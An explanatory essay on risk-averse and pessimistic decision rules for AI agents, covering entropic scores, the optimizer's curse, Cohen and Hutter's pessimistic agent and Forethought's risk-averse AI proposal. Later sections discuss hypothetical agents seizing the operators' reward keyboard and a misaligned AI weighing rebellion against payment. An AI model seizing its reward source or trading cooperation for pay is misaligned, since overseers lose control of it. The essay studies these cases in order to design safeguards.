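Risk aversion justifies a discount on money or some other resource, but not on utility, because utilities already reflect how the agent chooses between gambles. If $3 has a utility of 0 and $27 has a utility of 1, the utility of an amount in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that amount for sure and a gamble that gives $27 with probability p and $3 otherwise. The agent with logarithmic utility is indifferent between $9 and C, so $9 has a utility of 0.5.

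If the agent then subtracts a penalty from C's expected utility, it counts its dislike of risk twice. The possible utilities are 0 and 1, so their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and with λ = 0.5 the score is 0.25. This is the utility of about $5.20, so the agent would prefer a sure $6 to C. But the utility of $9 was 0.5 only because the agent considered C as good as $9, so the utilities already included its dislike of risk before the penalty.

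Using the entropic score on utilities instead of a penalty avoids dominated choices, but it is equivalent to maximising the expected value of a more sharply curved utility function. If that function describes the choices the agent wants to make, it is the agent's real utility function and the original one was wrong.

This objection applies only when the numbers are utilities in this strict sense. A reward in machine learning is often just a count of points that nobody has checked against choices between gambles. The objection also doesn't rule out discounts that correct for mistaken probabilities or estimates.

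### Robustness to wrong probabilities

*Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) describes a decision maker who has a model of the world but fears that the data come from a somewhat different one. They can't say which alternative is right, and want an action that does acceptably well under every alternative close to the model.

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also known as relative entropy:

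D(q‖p) = E_q[log(q/p)]

Here p is the agent's belief about the reward, q is an alternative belief, and E_q is the average under q. The divergence is zero when q equals p, and it grows as q gives more probability to outcomes that are unlikely under p.

The agent then values an action by the smallest value, over all alternative beliefs q, of

E_q[r] + β D(q‖p)

The first term is low when the action looks bad under q. The second is a penalty equal to β times the divergence of q from p. When β is large, only beliefs close to p can produce the minimum.

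To find the minimum, define a tilted belief that gives low rewards more weight than p does:

q\*(r) = p(r) exp(−r/β) / Z, where Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)]

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

r = −β log Z − β log(q\*(r)/p(r))

Substituting this for r in the quantity to be minimised cancels the terms in p and leaves

E_q[r] + β D(q‖p) = −β log Z + β D(q‖q\*)

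The first term on the right is the same for every q. The second is never negative and is zero only when q = q\*. The minimum is therefore −β log Z, or

−β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

which is the entropic score.

For B at β = 10, tilting the belief raises the probability of the lower reward from 50% to 69%, which lowers B's mean from 12 to 10.48. Adding the divergence penalty of 0.74 gives a score of 11.22.

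*The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) gives two readings of this result, known as the Donsker–Varadhan formula. The worst-case side describes an agent that distrusts its beliefs, while the other side describes an agent that accepts its beliefs and maximises an expected exponential utility. Because the two sides are always equal, both agents rank every action the same way, so an observer who sees only their choices can't tell which motive each agent has.

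If the reward is normally distributed, tilting the belief lowers the mean by variance/β and leaves the variance unchanged. The charge for the divergence is variance/(2β), half the size of the drop, so the score is again

mean − variance/(2β)

With β = 10 and the means and variances of the running example, A scores 9.95, B 11.2 and C 7.8, so B ranks first. For C, the worst-case mean is only 0.6, and the charge adds back 7.2. (The exact score of C's coin toss is higher, at 9.06, because a coin toss can't produce the very low rewards that a normal distribution allows. The ranking is the same.)

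The agent can also set a limit on the divergence instead of a price. Suppose it considers every belief with a divergence of at most η. For a normal distribution, lowering the mean by δ produces a divergence of δ²/(2 × variance), so the lowest mean within the limit is

mean − √(2η) × standard deviation

This is the standard-deviation penalty, and λ = 0.5 corresponds to η = 0.125. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, a lecture based on Hansen and Sargent's work, calls the version that penalizes departures from the baseline model "multiplier preferences" and the version that limits them "constraint preferences". Both express a dislike of unknown probabilities, which the lecture distinguishes from a dislike of gambles with known probabilities.

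The robustness argument therefore supports a discount for ignorance but not for chance. An agent that is certain a coin is fair has no reason to plan for a biased one. If B and C have the same pairs of models as before and A's spread is all due to chance, the variance of the models' means is 0 for A, 4 for B and 16 for C. Applying the formula to these variances alone, with β still at 10, gives scores of 10 for A, 11.8 for B and 14.2 for C, so C now ranks first, as it did under the ensemble minimum.

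An agent may also doubt whether any of its models is right. *Risk ambiguity and misspecification* distinguishes this doubt from uncertainty about how much weight each model deserves. Disagreement between the models of B reflects only uncertainty about which of them to believe. Some agents guard against model error more directly by planning for the worst of several complete models of the world.

### When uncertainty raises the score

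Reversing the sign of β turns the discount into a bonus. For normally distributed rewards, the score becomes mean + variance/(2β). With β = 10, A scores 10.05, B scores 12.8 and C scores 22.2. C now ranks first because its reward is so uncertain.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives both signs from how developers train language models on human feedback. Training maximizes the reward model's score, r, minus β times the policy's divergence from a reference model. Under the best policy, the probability of each answer is proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(r/β).

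If r is uncertain, one can average the multiplier exp(r/β) over the possible rewards. The answer then has the same probability as if its reward were certain to be

β log E[exp(r/β)]

The exponential function curves upwards, so the average multiplier is larger than the multiplier for the average reward, and uncertain answers become more likely. This version comes from a Bayesian argument that treats exp(r/β) as proportional to the probability that an answer counts as optimal. The pessimistic version comes from imagining an opponent who picks the rewards and is penalized by β for each unit of divergence from the agent's beliefs.

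One can also treat uncertainty neutrally by averaging the training objective over the possible rewards. The objective is linear in the reward, so this replaces r with its mean. Uncertainty about the reward therefore justifies a penalty only when combined with a decision to prepare for a bad case.

The robustness argument also doesn't determine how large the penalty should be. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* proposes a variance weight of 1/(2β), reusing the β from training. But in training, β controls how far the policy can move from the reference model, while in the worst-case calculation it controls how far the rewards can move from the agent's beliefs. The researchers acknowledge that the two values can differ and say they set them equal for simplicity. The variance is also hard to estimate accurately, with a typical relative error of about 71% when using an ensemble of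 five reward models.

### The optimizer's curse

An agent that compares many actions has a further reason to discount the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the action with the highest estimate turns out, on average, worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because an overestimated action is more likely to be picked than an underestimated one.

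Suppose three actions have the same true value, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With 30 actions, the average overestimate is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The disappointment is smaller when the true values differ, because the best action is then often chosen for its true value. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the agent picks the best action 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.07 and the agent picks the best action 98% of the time. These numbers come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which fixed a simulation error. The original article had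 reported an average disappointment of only 0.22 for values one standard deviation apart.

The relevant spread here is the error in the agent's estimate of an action's mean, not the randomness of the outcome. If the agent knows that action C yields 3 or 27 with equal probability, it also knows that C's mean is exactly 15, so there is no estimation error that could make it more likely to choose C.

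An inflated estimate doesn't always lead to a bad choice. In the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman says the problem is the overoptimistic estimate, not the decision. If all the estimates are equally reliable and the agent has no other information, the action with the highest estimate is still the best choice, and subtracting the same penalty from every action doesn't change which one the agent picks.

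Choosing the action with the highest estimate works less well when some estimates are much less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), titotal simulates a charity evaluator choosing between 30 programmes whose true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 50 for half the programmes and 200 for the other half. The programme with the highest estimate comes from the less reliable half 93% of the time, and it is usually the wrong choice. Choosing only from the more reliable half saves nearly twice as many lives.

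### Shrinking estimates instead of penalising them

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior, which is what the agent believed about such actions before making the estimate. When the prior and the errors are both normal, the result is a weighted average:

shrunk estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean

α = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

Reliable estimates keep most of their weight, and unreliable ones move most of the way to the prior mean.

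We can apply this to the running example by treating each action's spread as estimation error and assuming that the true values of such actions have a mean of 8 and a variance of 16. The table compares the results with those of a standard-deviation penalty and adds an action D, whose estimate is below the prior mean.

| Action | Estimate | Standard deviation of error | α | Shrunk estimate | Penalised score at λ = 0.5 |
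|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0.94 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| B | 12 | 4 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 15 | 12 | 0.1 | 8.7 | 9 |
| D | 6 | 4 | 0.5 | 7 | 4 |

Both methods rank B first, but they discount the actions by different amounts. The weight on the standard deviation would have to be 0.12 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.53 for C to match the shrunk estimates. No single weight works for all three, because shrinkage also depends on how far the estimate is from the prior mean.

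The difference is clearest for D. Shrinkage raises its estimate from 6 to 7, since an unusually low estimate is probably too low. An agent that shrinks its estimates would therefore pick D over an action known to be worth 6.5, while an agent that subtracts a penalty would pick the known action however small the penalty, because a penalty can only lower D's score from 6.

titotal stresses that α depends on the size of the errors relative to the variation in true values. If C came from a group of actions whose true values had a standard deviation of 12 instead of 4, its α would be 0.5 and its shrunk estimate 11.5, ahead of B. A penalty based on C's error alone would stay the same.

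Shrinkage removes the average disappointment because it gives the average true value of each action given all the estimates, which is what the agent needs when it chooses. An unbiased estimate is instead correct on average over many possible errors for a fixed true value. Once the agent has conditioned on all the estimates, learning which one is highest adds no information, so the selection introduces no further bias.

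In titotal's simulation, shrinkage shifts the choice to the more reliable half 90% of the time, and the choice between the two halves is then right about 75% of the time. But the simulated evaluator knows the true spread of effects and errors, which a real one would have to estimate. Errors can also be correlated, for example if several estimates rely on the same disease statistics. Correlation weakens the curse, so a correction that assumes independent errors discounts too much. The charity evaluator GiveWell doesn't correct for the curse explicitly, but it multiplies the estimated effect of deworming programmes by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from one experiment. A flat penalty is simpler to apply than shrinkage because it doesn't use a prior, but it therefore ignores any information a prior would provide.

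### Whether a Bayesian agent needs a penalty

If the agent's expected values come from a good prior and correct updating, they already include shrinkage, and a further penalty for estimation error would correct for the optimiser's curse twice. *AISC team report: Soft-optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* (2023) states more generally that an agent with an ideal belief distribution should simply maximise expected utility, because its beliefs already allow for any overestimates. It adds that such beliefs are out of reach in practice, since a good prior is hard to specify and exact updating takes too much computation.

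Abram Demski, in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), questions the assumption behind the argument. A Bayesian agent's estimates are guaranteed not to disappoint only relative to its own prior. Extending that guarantee to the world usually requires assuming realizability, meaning that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true. This will often be false, because an agent that is only a small part of the world can't represent all of it. Demski would also require calibration, under which an agent whose high estimates have repeatedly disappointed must lower them. This works for estimates of a familiar size, but it offers little protection for extreme estimates the agent has rarely seen, which are the ones a powerful search is likely to find.

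*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) constructs a case in which a generally accurate model is wrong about the action the agent chooses. For example, a drug's benefit might rise steadily to 100 as the dose goes from 0 to 0.99, then fall to 0 at a dose of 1. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited data from randomly chosen doses. The line's typical error is only about 6, but it predicts that the best dose is 1, with a benefit of 99.5, when the true benefit at that dose is 0.

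This example counters the claim that a Bayesian agent never needs a penalty, but it doesn't show that a penalty would help. With unlimited data, all the models in an ensemble of such lines would be identical, so a penalty on their disagreement would be zero.

Shrinkage doesn't always help either. Bastani and colleagues give a second example in which the model family does include the true model, but the analyst uses regularisation, which pulls a model's coefficients towards zero to keep it from fitting noise. Refugees can go to either of two cities, and a personal trait affects their job prospects equally in both. Nearly all past refugees went to the second city, so the analyst can't tell from the data whether the trait matters in both cities or only in the second. The regularised model splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. It then predicts that refugees with low values of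 the trait would do better in the first city, although the choice of city makes no difference. Repeating the analysis on fresh data gives nearly the same wrong answer.

Bastani and colleagues also tested the problem in a simulation of refugee resettlement with 43 locations, built so that no way of assigning refugees could raise expected employment. Evaluations that relied on a predictive model still showed gains of around 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% that researchers had reported for real matching systems. An evaluation can avoid this bias by using only the recorded outcomes of refugees who went where the new policy would have sent them, and reweighting those outcomes by how likely each placement was. With so many locations, few records match, so the estimate is noisy. After they shared their criticism, the developers of one real matching system evaluated it without relying on a predictive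 model and still found gains.

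## Agents that plan for the worst plausible model

An agent that does not trust any single probability distribution can keep a set of them. It values each plan under the distribution in the set that is least favourable to that plan, then picks the plan with the highest value. Taking the minimum of an ensemble's estimates is a small example. Economists have worked out which preferences lead to this rule, and AI researchers have applied it to agents that hold many complete models of the world.

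### Choosing with a set of probabilities

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns, each holding 100 balls, which are red or black. The first urn has 50 of each colour, and the mix in the second is unknown. A person picks an urn and a colour, and wins $100 if a ball drawn from that urn has that colour. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, report that people usually don't care which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability explains this. If people are indifferent between the colours in the second urn, they must give each a probability of one half, as in the first urn, so they should find all four bets equally good.

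Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people know too little about the second urn to settle on one probability. They consider a set C of distributions instead, and value each bet by its lowest expected utility:

value = min over P in C of E_P[u]

This rule is called maxmin expected utility. Suppose someone thinks the share of red balls in the second urn could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, and their utility is proportional to money. A bet on either colour in that urn is then worth $30 to them, while a bet on the first urn is worth $50.

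If a fair coin decides which colour to bet on in the second urn, the chance of winning is one half whatever the mix of colours, so this combined bet is worth $50, more than either of the bets it combines. Ordinary expected utility theory rules this out through its independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third option never changes their ranking. Gilboa and Schmeidler require the ranking to stay the same only when the third option has the same value in every state of the world. They add that a mixture of two equally good options must be at least as good as either. Together with standard conditions such as transitivity, these axioms hold exactly when the agent maximises its minimum expected utility over some closed, convex set of distributions.

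A convex set contains every weighted average of its members. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) explains that adding these averages doesn't change the agent's decisions, because an average of expected values is never below the lowest of them. An agent that takes the minimum over an ensemble therefore already follows the maxmin rule.

The theorem leaves open which distributions belong in the set. Someone who considers every possible mix in the second urn, from all black to all red, values a bet on it at nothing. A useful worst-case rule needs some way to leave out the least plausible possibilities. (The entropic score is a softer worst case, since it charges for distant beliefs instead of excluding them.)

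### The pessimistic agent

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) let the agent's beliefs determine the set of plausible models. Their agent has a countable collection of world-models. Each model uses the full history of actions, observations and rewards to assign probabilities to the next observation and reward. The agent starts with a prior probability for every model and updates it by Bayes' rule.

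At each step the agent takes its most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a share β. (This β is unrelated to the β of the entropic score.) It then finds the policy π with the highest minimum value among those models:

best policy = argmax over π of min over ν of V_ν(π)

Here ν is one of the selected models, and V_ν(π) is the expected total of future rewards under that model, with later rewards discounted and the result scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

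For example, suppose the agent has three models and two plans.

| Plan | Model 1 (belief 0.6) | Model 2 (belief 0.3) | Model 3 (belief 0.1) | Minimum at β = 0.85 | Minimum at β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

At β = 0.85 the first two models are enough, since they cover 0.9 of the agent's belief, and the agent picks P. At β = 0.95 it needs all three. The third model predicts that P is worthless, so the agent picks Q.

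An agent that maximises expected value would pick P, which has an average value of 0.78. If it also penalised the standard deviation of the models' predictions, it would switch to Q at a penalty weight of about 0.3. The penalty weights every model by its probability, whereas the pessimistic agent either counts a model fully or ignores it. If the pessimistic agent's belief in the third model fell to 0.04, the other two would cover 0.96, so it would ignore the third and return to P even at β = 0.95.

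### Deferring to a mentor

Like a penalty on ignorance, pessimism keeps the agent away from plans it has not tried, such as P, so Cohen and Hutter give the agent a mentor that can choose an action for it. The mentor could be a human or a policy already known to be safe.

The agent also has beliefs about the mentor's policy. To decide whether to defer, it samples one world-model and one mentor-model according to their current probabilities, and calculates the value of the mentor's policy in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own best minimum plus a positive random number, or if its best minimum is zero.

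Suppose the sampled value is 0.9 and the random number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. At β = 0.95 the agent's best minimum is 0.7, so it defers if the random number is below 0.2, which has a probability of 10%. At β = 0.85 its best minimum is 0.8, and the probability that it defers is 5%. More pessimism lowers the agent's estimate of what it can achieve alone, so it asks for help more often.

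Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, the agent's policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. The proof relies on Bayesian updating. If the true world-model is in the collection, every other model either comes to agree with it about the results of the agent's actions or loses its probability. If the mentor's policy remained clearly better than the agent's, the agent would keep deferring, and its models would come to predict the results of the mentor's policy accurately. That policy's value under the worst plausible model would then rise to its true value, and the agent could follow the policy without help.

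The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 0.5. The agent chooses the better action more than half the time in the long run, for any β.

These performance results apply only in the limit of infinite time. Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long the agent takes to approach that performance, and they note that no agent can have a guaranteed bound on its losses in every environment, because some contain traps it cannot recover from.

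Later work on asking for help starts from the problem of irreversible mistakes. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent maximises the product of these payoffs. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The goal is for the agent to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor it asks for help over long periods, while asking at a rate that goes to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes a simple rule for this, in which the agent asks for help unless its situation is close to one it has already asked about.

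### Avoiding unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem is that, for a given event E, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause E for the first time. If E does happen, an action by the mentor will probably have caused it.

To see why, suppose E is the destruction of a power grid. The agent's collection includes a doomsday model, which matches the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before E happens, the doomsday model and the true model fit the data equally well, so Bayes' rule keeps their probabilities in the same ratio and no observation can rule out the doomsday model. If β is high enough to include it, any plan that starts by causing E has a minimum value of zero. The agent prefers any plan with a positive minimum, and if it has none, it defers to the mentor.

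This can fail if misleading data make the true model look improbable, because the doomsday model then becomes improbable too and may drop out of the set. Doob's martingale inequality limits the risk: the chance that the true model's probability ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. The result is

P(the agent never causes E first) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the prior probability of the doomsday model. Unlike the performance results, this bound covers the agent's whole life.

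The required β can be very high. Suppose the true model has a prior probability of 1% and the doomsday model a tenth of that, so w = 0.001. A 99% guarantee then requires a β of at least 0.99999. At β = 0.95 the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone first, so that the true model becomes much more probable before the agent takes over. If the true model's probability rose to 90%, w would be 0.09 and a β of 0.9991 would be enough.

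The theorem also needs several assumptions, most importantly that the true world-model is in the agent's collection. The collection must also contain the doomsday model for E, which Cohen and Hutter ensure by including every world-model that runs within certain limits on time and memory. Designers therefore don't have to define the catastrophes they fear, but they do need to know roughly how much computation it takes to tell whether one has happened. The performance results also assume that the mentor's policy is among the agent's mentor-models and that actual rewards always stay above some positive lower bound. Without that bound, the agent might keep deferring because its best minimum is zero.

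The guarantee applies to actions that cause E immediately. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), a forum post summarising the paper, adds that taking an action that will probably lead to E later is itself an event, so the theorem can cover it too. But recognising that event may take more computation than recognising E, which could put it outside the limits.

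### Seizing the source of reward

Suppose human operators evaluate an AI agent's work and type its reward on a keyboard. In one model, the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, while in another it depends only on which keys someone presses. The models predict the same rewards as long as the operators control the keyboard, but under the second model the agent could get the maximum reward by taking over the keyboard.

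Suppose the agent gives the keyboard model a probability of 0.7 and the satisfaction model 0.3. Ordinary work is worth 0.6 under both. Seizing the keyboard is worth 1 under the keyboard model and 0.05 under the satisfaction model, for an average of 0.715, so an agent that maximises expected value seizes it. It may also seize the keyboard just to find out which model is right.

An agent with β = 0.95 includes both models. Seizing the keyboard then has a minimum value of 0.05, so the agent keeps working. Ordinary work never gives it evidence against the satisfaction model, for the same reason that nothing rules out a doomsday model before the doomsday it predicts.

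Cohen and Hutter present this argument as informal motivation and don't claim it is conclusive. It fails if the satisfaction model is too improbable to be in the set. At β = 0.95, for example, a satisfaction model with probability 0.04 would be excluded, and the agent would plan as if only the keys mattered. Even so, michaelcohen expects this kind of restraint to appear at much lower values of β than the theorem needs to rule out a catastrophe with high probability.

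### When the true world is not in the set

The assumption that the true world is in the agent's collection of models is called realizability, and Abram Demski questioned it for ordinary Bayesian agents. If the true world isn't in the collection, all the selected models may predict that a disastrous plan is safe, and taking the minimum over them doesn't help. Cohen and Hutter answer that the assumption would be harmless if the collection included every computable probabilistic world-model, but no real computer could work with such a collection.

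Other methods for bounding harm depend on the same assumption. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) derives an upper limit on the probability that an action is harmful. The limit is the largest product, across all theories, of a theory's current probability and the probability of harm it predicts, divided by δ times the prior probability of the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the limit holds at every step. If δ is 0.1 and the true theory has a prior of 1%, a theory that predicts certain harm raises the limit to 10% even if that theory's current probability is only 0.01%.

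Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, argue that realizability is especially doubtful when the world contains other agents as capable as the learner. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. To do well against every strategy in that class, Bob may need one from outside it, which would make Alice's assumption false.

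Kosoy and Pathak study learners whose hypotheses describe the world only partly. For each action, a hypothesis gives a set of outcome distributions instead of a single one, and an adversary picks from the set every round. One hypothesis must still be correct. The learner tries to match the best worst-case reward it could get if it knew which one. In one case with linear constraints, they found an efficient algorithm whose total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero. This case is close to the limit of what is feasible, because the problem becomes NP-hard when the possible outcomes form a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball.

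### Safe settings and useful settings

Cohen and Hutter's agent is far harder to run than these simpler learners. Even a version that only approximates the best plan has to consider every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to some horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an allowed error of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. If each step has two possible actions, two observations and three rewards, the number of sequences has nearly 500 digits.

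michaelcohen suggests approximating the minimum with an adversary, which would search for a simple world-model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad. The guarantee depends on the set actually containing the doomsday model, however, so an adversary that fails to find it gives no protection. michaelcohen acknowledges that practical approximations might lose the safety results.

The agent may also be too cautious to be useful. michaelcohen doubts that it would do much at a β where we could be confident it was safe. In a comment on michaelcohen's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggests that such an agent might always defer to the mentor. The theorem guarantees that deferral eventually dies out at any β below 1, but not how soon, so the agent could still defer for as long as anyone would want to use it.

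Cohen and Hutter are more optimistic. They expect a 99% pessimistic agent to exploit any pattern it is more than 99% sure is real, and they think humans often miss such patterns. But in the power grid example, the safety guarantee needed a β of 0.99999. At that level the agent could act only on patterns it was almost completely sure of, so the argument that it would outperform a human is much weaker.

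More broadly, it isn't clear to Shah that a method that uses no information about what people value can be both safe enough to rule out all catastrophes and useful enough to replace other AI techniques. The theorem illustrates the problem, because it applies to every kind of unprecedented event. A β high enough to stop the agent from causing a new disaster also stops it from being the first to produce an equally improbable and equally simple benefit.

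Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, measured how much reward an agent loses by being pessimistic in a small experiment. The agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. One gives 1 point 70% of the time, and the other gives 1 point 30% of the time. In risky worlds, the better arm also has a chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The pessimistic agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is better but plans for the worse of the safe and risky cases.

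When 99% of worlds were risky, the pessimistic agent had a catastrophe rate of 4%. So did a Bayesian agent that knew the 99% figure and chose the arm with the higher expected reward. The same kind of Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 65% if it started out believing that only 1% of worlds were risky. When 99% of worlds were safe, the pessimistic agent had no catastrophes, compared with 1.5% for a Bayesian agent with correct beliefs. But the pessimistic agent's median loss, relative to an agent that knew everything about the world, was 39.6 points, equivalent to choosing the worse arm 99 times in a safe world. The Bayesian agent's median loss was 0.4 points.

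### Uncertainty about the reward itself

An agent can be uncertain about what its designer wants as well as about how the world works. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that must reach a target while preferring dirt to grass. Its designer writes a reward function for these terrains without considering lava, which the robot then encounters for the first time.

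Their method treats the written reward function as evidence about the intended one. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a given function if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written function | intended function) ∝ exp(k × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

Here k measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intended function. The training environment has no lava, so the reward for lava doesn't affect behaviour there. The designer's choices therefore give no evidence about whether lava is good or bad, and the robot remains uncertain.

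This uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot avoid lava. Suppose the reward for crossing a lava square is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, and taking the detour around it loses 2 points. The average reward for lava is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a sample of possible reward functions and plan for the worst of them. The shortcut then counts as −10, and the robot takes the detour.

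They tested this in a simulated grid world. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while lava covered 5% of the test maps. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain. In a harder version, it had only 50 numerical measurements for each square, none of which identified lava. Robots that used inverse reward design and planned for the worst case entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward function literally. The problem was much harder for all the robots when the designer's reward function relied on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

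The researchers also compared two ways of taking the worst case. The robot can use the worst sampled reward function for the whole path, or the worst one at each step. Suppose a path crosses two unfamiliar kinds of terrain. One sampled function gives them rewards of 5 and −5, and another gives −5 and 5. The path's total is 0 under both functions, but taking the worst case at each step gives −10. The step-by-step method was much more reliable in preliminary tests. The researchers suggest this is because it needs only one sampled function to give each dangerous terrain a low reward, whereas the whole-path method needs a single function that gives low rewards to all of them.

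Worst-case planning also needs a reference point for comparing reward functions. Suppose one reward function gives 10 to action X and 8 to action Y, while another gives 1 to X and 2 to Y. The worst cases are 1 and 2, so the robot picks Y. Adding 20 to both of the second function's rewards doesn't change which action that function favours, but the worst cases become 10 and 8, so the robot picks X. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several ways of fixing a common zero. Giving the starting position a reward of zero encourages the robot to stay where it is when it is very uncertain. Giving the average behaviour from training a reward of zero under every function worked best, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps.

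*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), which builds on this method, describes its aim as choosing actions whose possible rewards have low variance. But a variance penalty can lead the robot to choose a dominated action, so it can favour a different action from worst-case planning.

The method works only if the robot considers some reward function close to the intended one. For instance, if it saw terrain only as colour values and considered only weighted sums of those values as rewards, it might be unable to represent a preference for dirt over both grass and lava. Even with a suitable set of functions, a cautious robot avoids a pot of gold that its designer forgot to mention, just as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer about such cases.

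## Training AI agents to be risk-averse about resources

Besides penalizing spread when an agent scores its predictions, designers could change the agent's goals so that a huge gain is worth barely more to it than a modest one. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, Forethought, June 2026) proposes training AI systems to value money and computing power this way. The training is meant as a failsafe in case an AI turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

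### Paying an AI to cooperate

Suppose an AI has ended up wanting to make as many paperclips as possible. If it starts making them openly, its developers will modify it or shut it down, so it loses little by trying to seize control instead. Forethought suggests paying the AI for its work and letting it spend the money as it likes, subject to some vetting. The AI would then lose its future income if it rebelled and failed.

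The difficulty is the price. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount, and gives itself a 50% chance of taking over the universe, will refuse any certain payment smaller than half the universe. Even if people were willing to pay that much, the AI might not believe them. An AI for which extra resources have diminishing marginal utility would settle for far less. The proposed utility function is

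u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments, and α controls how quickly extra money loses its value. This is the exponential utility behind the entropic score, with β = 1/α. At α = 0.01, a coin toss between $100 and nothing is worth a sure $38 to the AI, so it would rather have $40.

Like other discounts based on risk aversion, this one applies to uncertainty from both chance and ignorance, and it doesn't need an ensemble. It is close to a variance penalty for small gambles but not for large ones. A variance penalty with the matching weight of 0.005 would make the AI turn down a free 99% chance of $1 million, while under exponential utility it would value that chance as much as a certain $461. With exponential utility, the AI always prefers more money to less, but gains beyond the first few hundred dollars add little utility.

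### The price of cooperation

Suppose a successful rebellion brings the AI an arbitrarily large sum and a failed one leaves it with nothing. Utility never exceeds 1, so a 50% chance of success is worth at most 0.5. If the AI cooperates, it expects people to keep their promise to pay x dollars with a probability of only 51%. It prefers to cooperate if

0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which rearranges to exp(−0.01x) < 1/51, or

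x > 100 log 51 ≈ 393.18

An offer of $394 is therefore enough, however much the AI could gain by rebelling. More generally, if the AI expects payment with probability p and a successful rebellion with probability q, the offer must exceed

(1/α) log(p / (p − q))

With p at 90% and q still at 50%, the price falls to $81. With p at 50.1%, it rises only to $622.

The $394 is a present value, equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future income at 10% a year. Forethought recommends paying tens to thousands of times more, in case developers have misjudged the AI's attitude to risk or its trust in them.

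A wide range of α values would work. At α = 0.000001, the AI is nearly risk-neutral about sums of $1,000, and the price of cooperation is about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be worth paying for very capable work. But α can also be too high. Above about 0.07, the AI prefers a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of $394.

Rabin used choices like these as evidence against exponential utility as a description of people. Here they are the purpose of the design.

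### Why constant absolute risk aversion

Absolute risk aversion is the curvature of a utility function relative to its slope, −u″(w)/u′(w). For exponential utility it equals α at every level of wealth, so economists call this preference constant absolute risk aversion (CARA).

With CARA utility, the AI's choices don't depend on its wealth, because adding a fixed sum to every outcome raises every option's entropic score equally. Adding the same independent gamble to every option, which economists call background risk, also changes every score equally. Unlike the agent with logarithmic utility, a CARA agent would not take more risk as its wages accumulated. Trainers can also tell which choice is correct without knowing what the AI thinks it owns or expects to earn.

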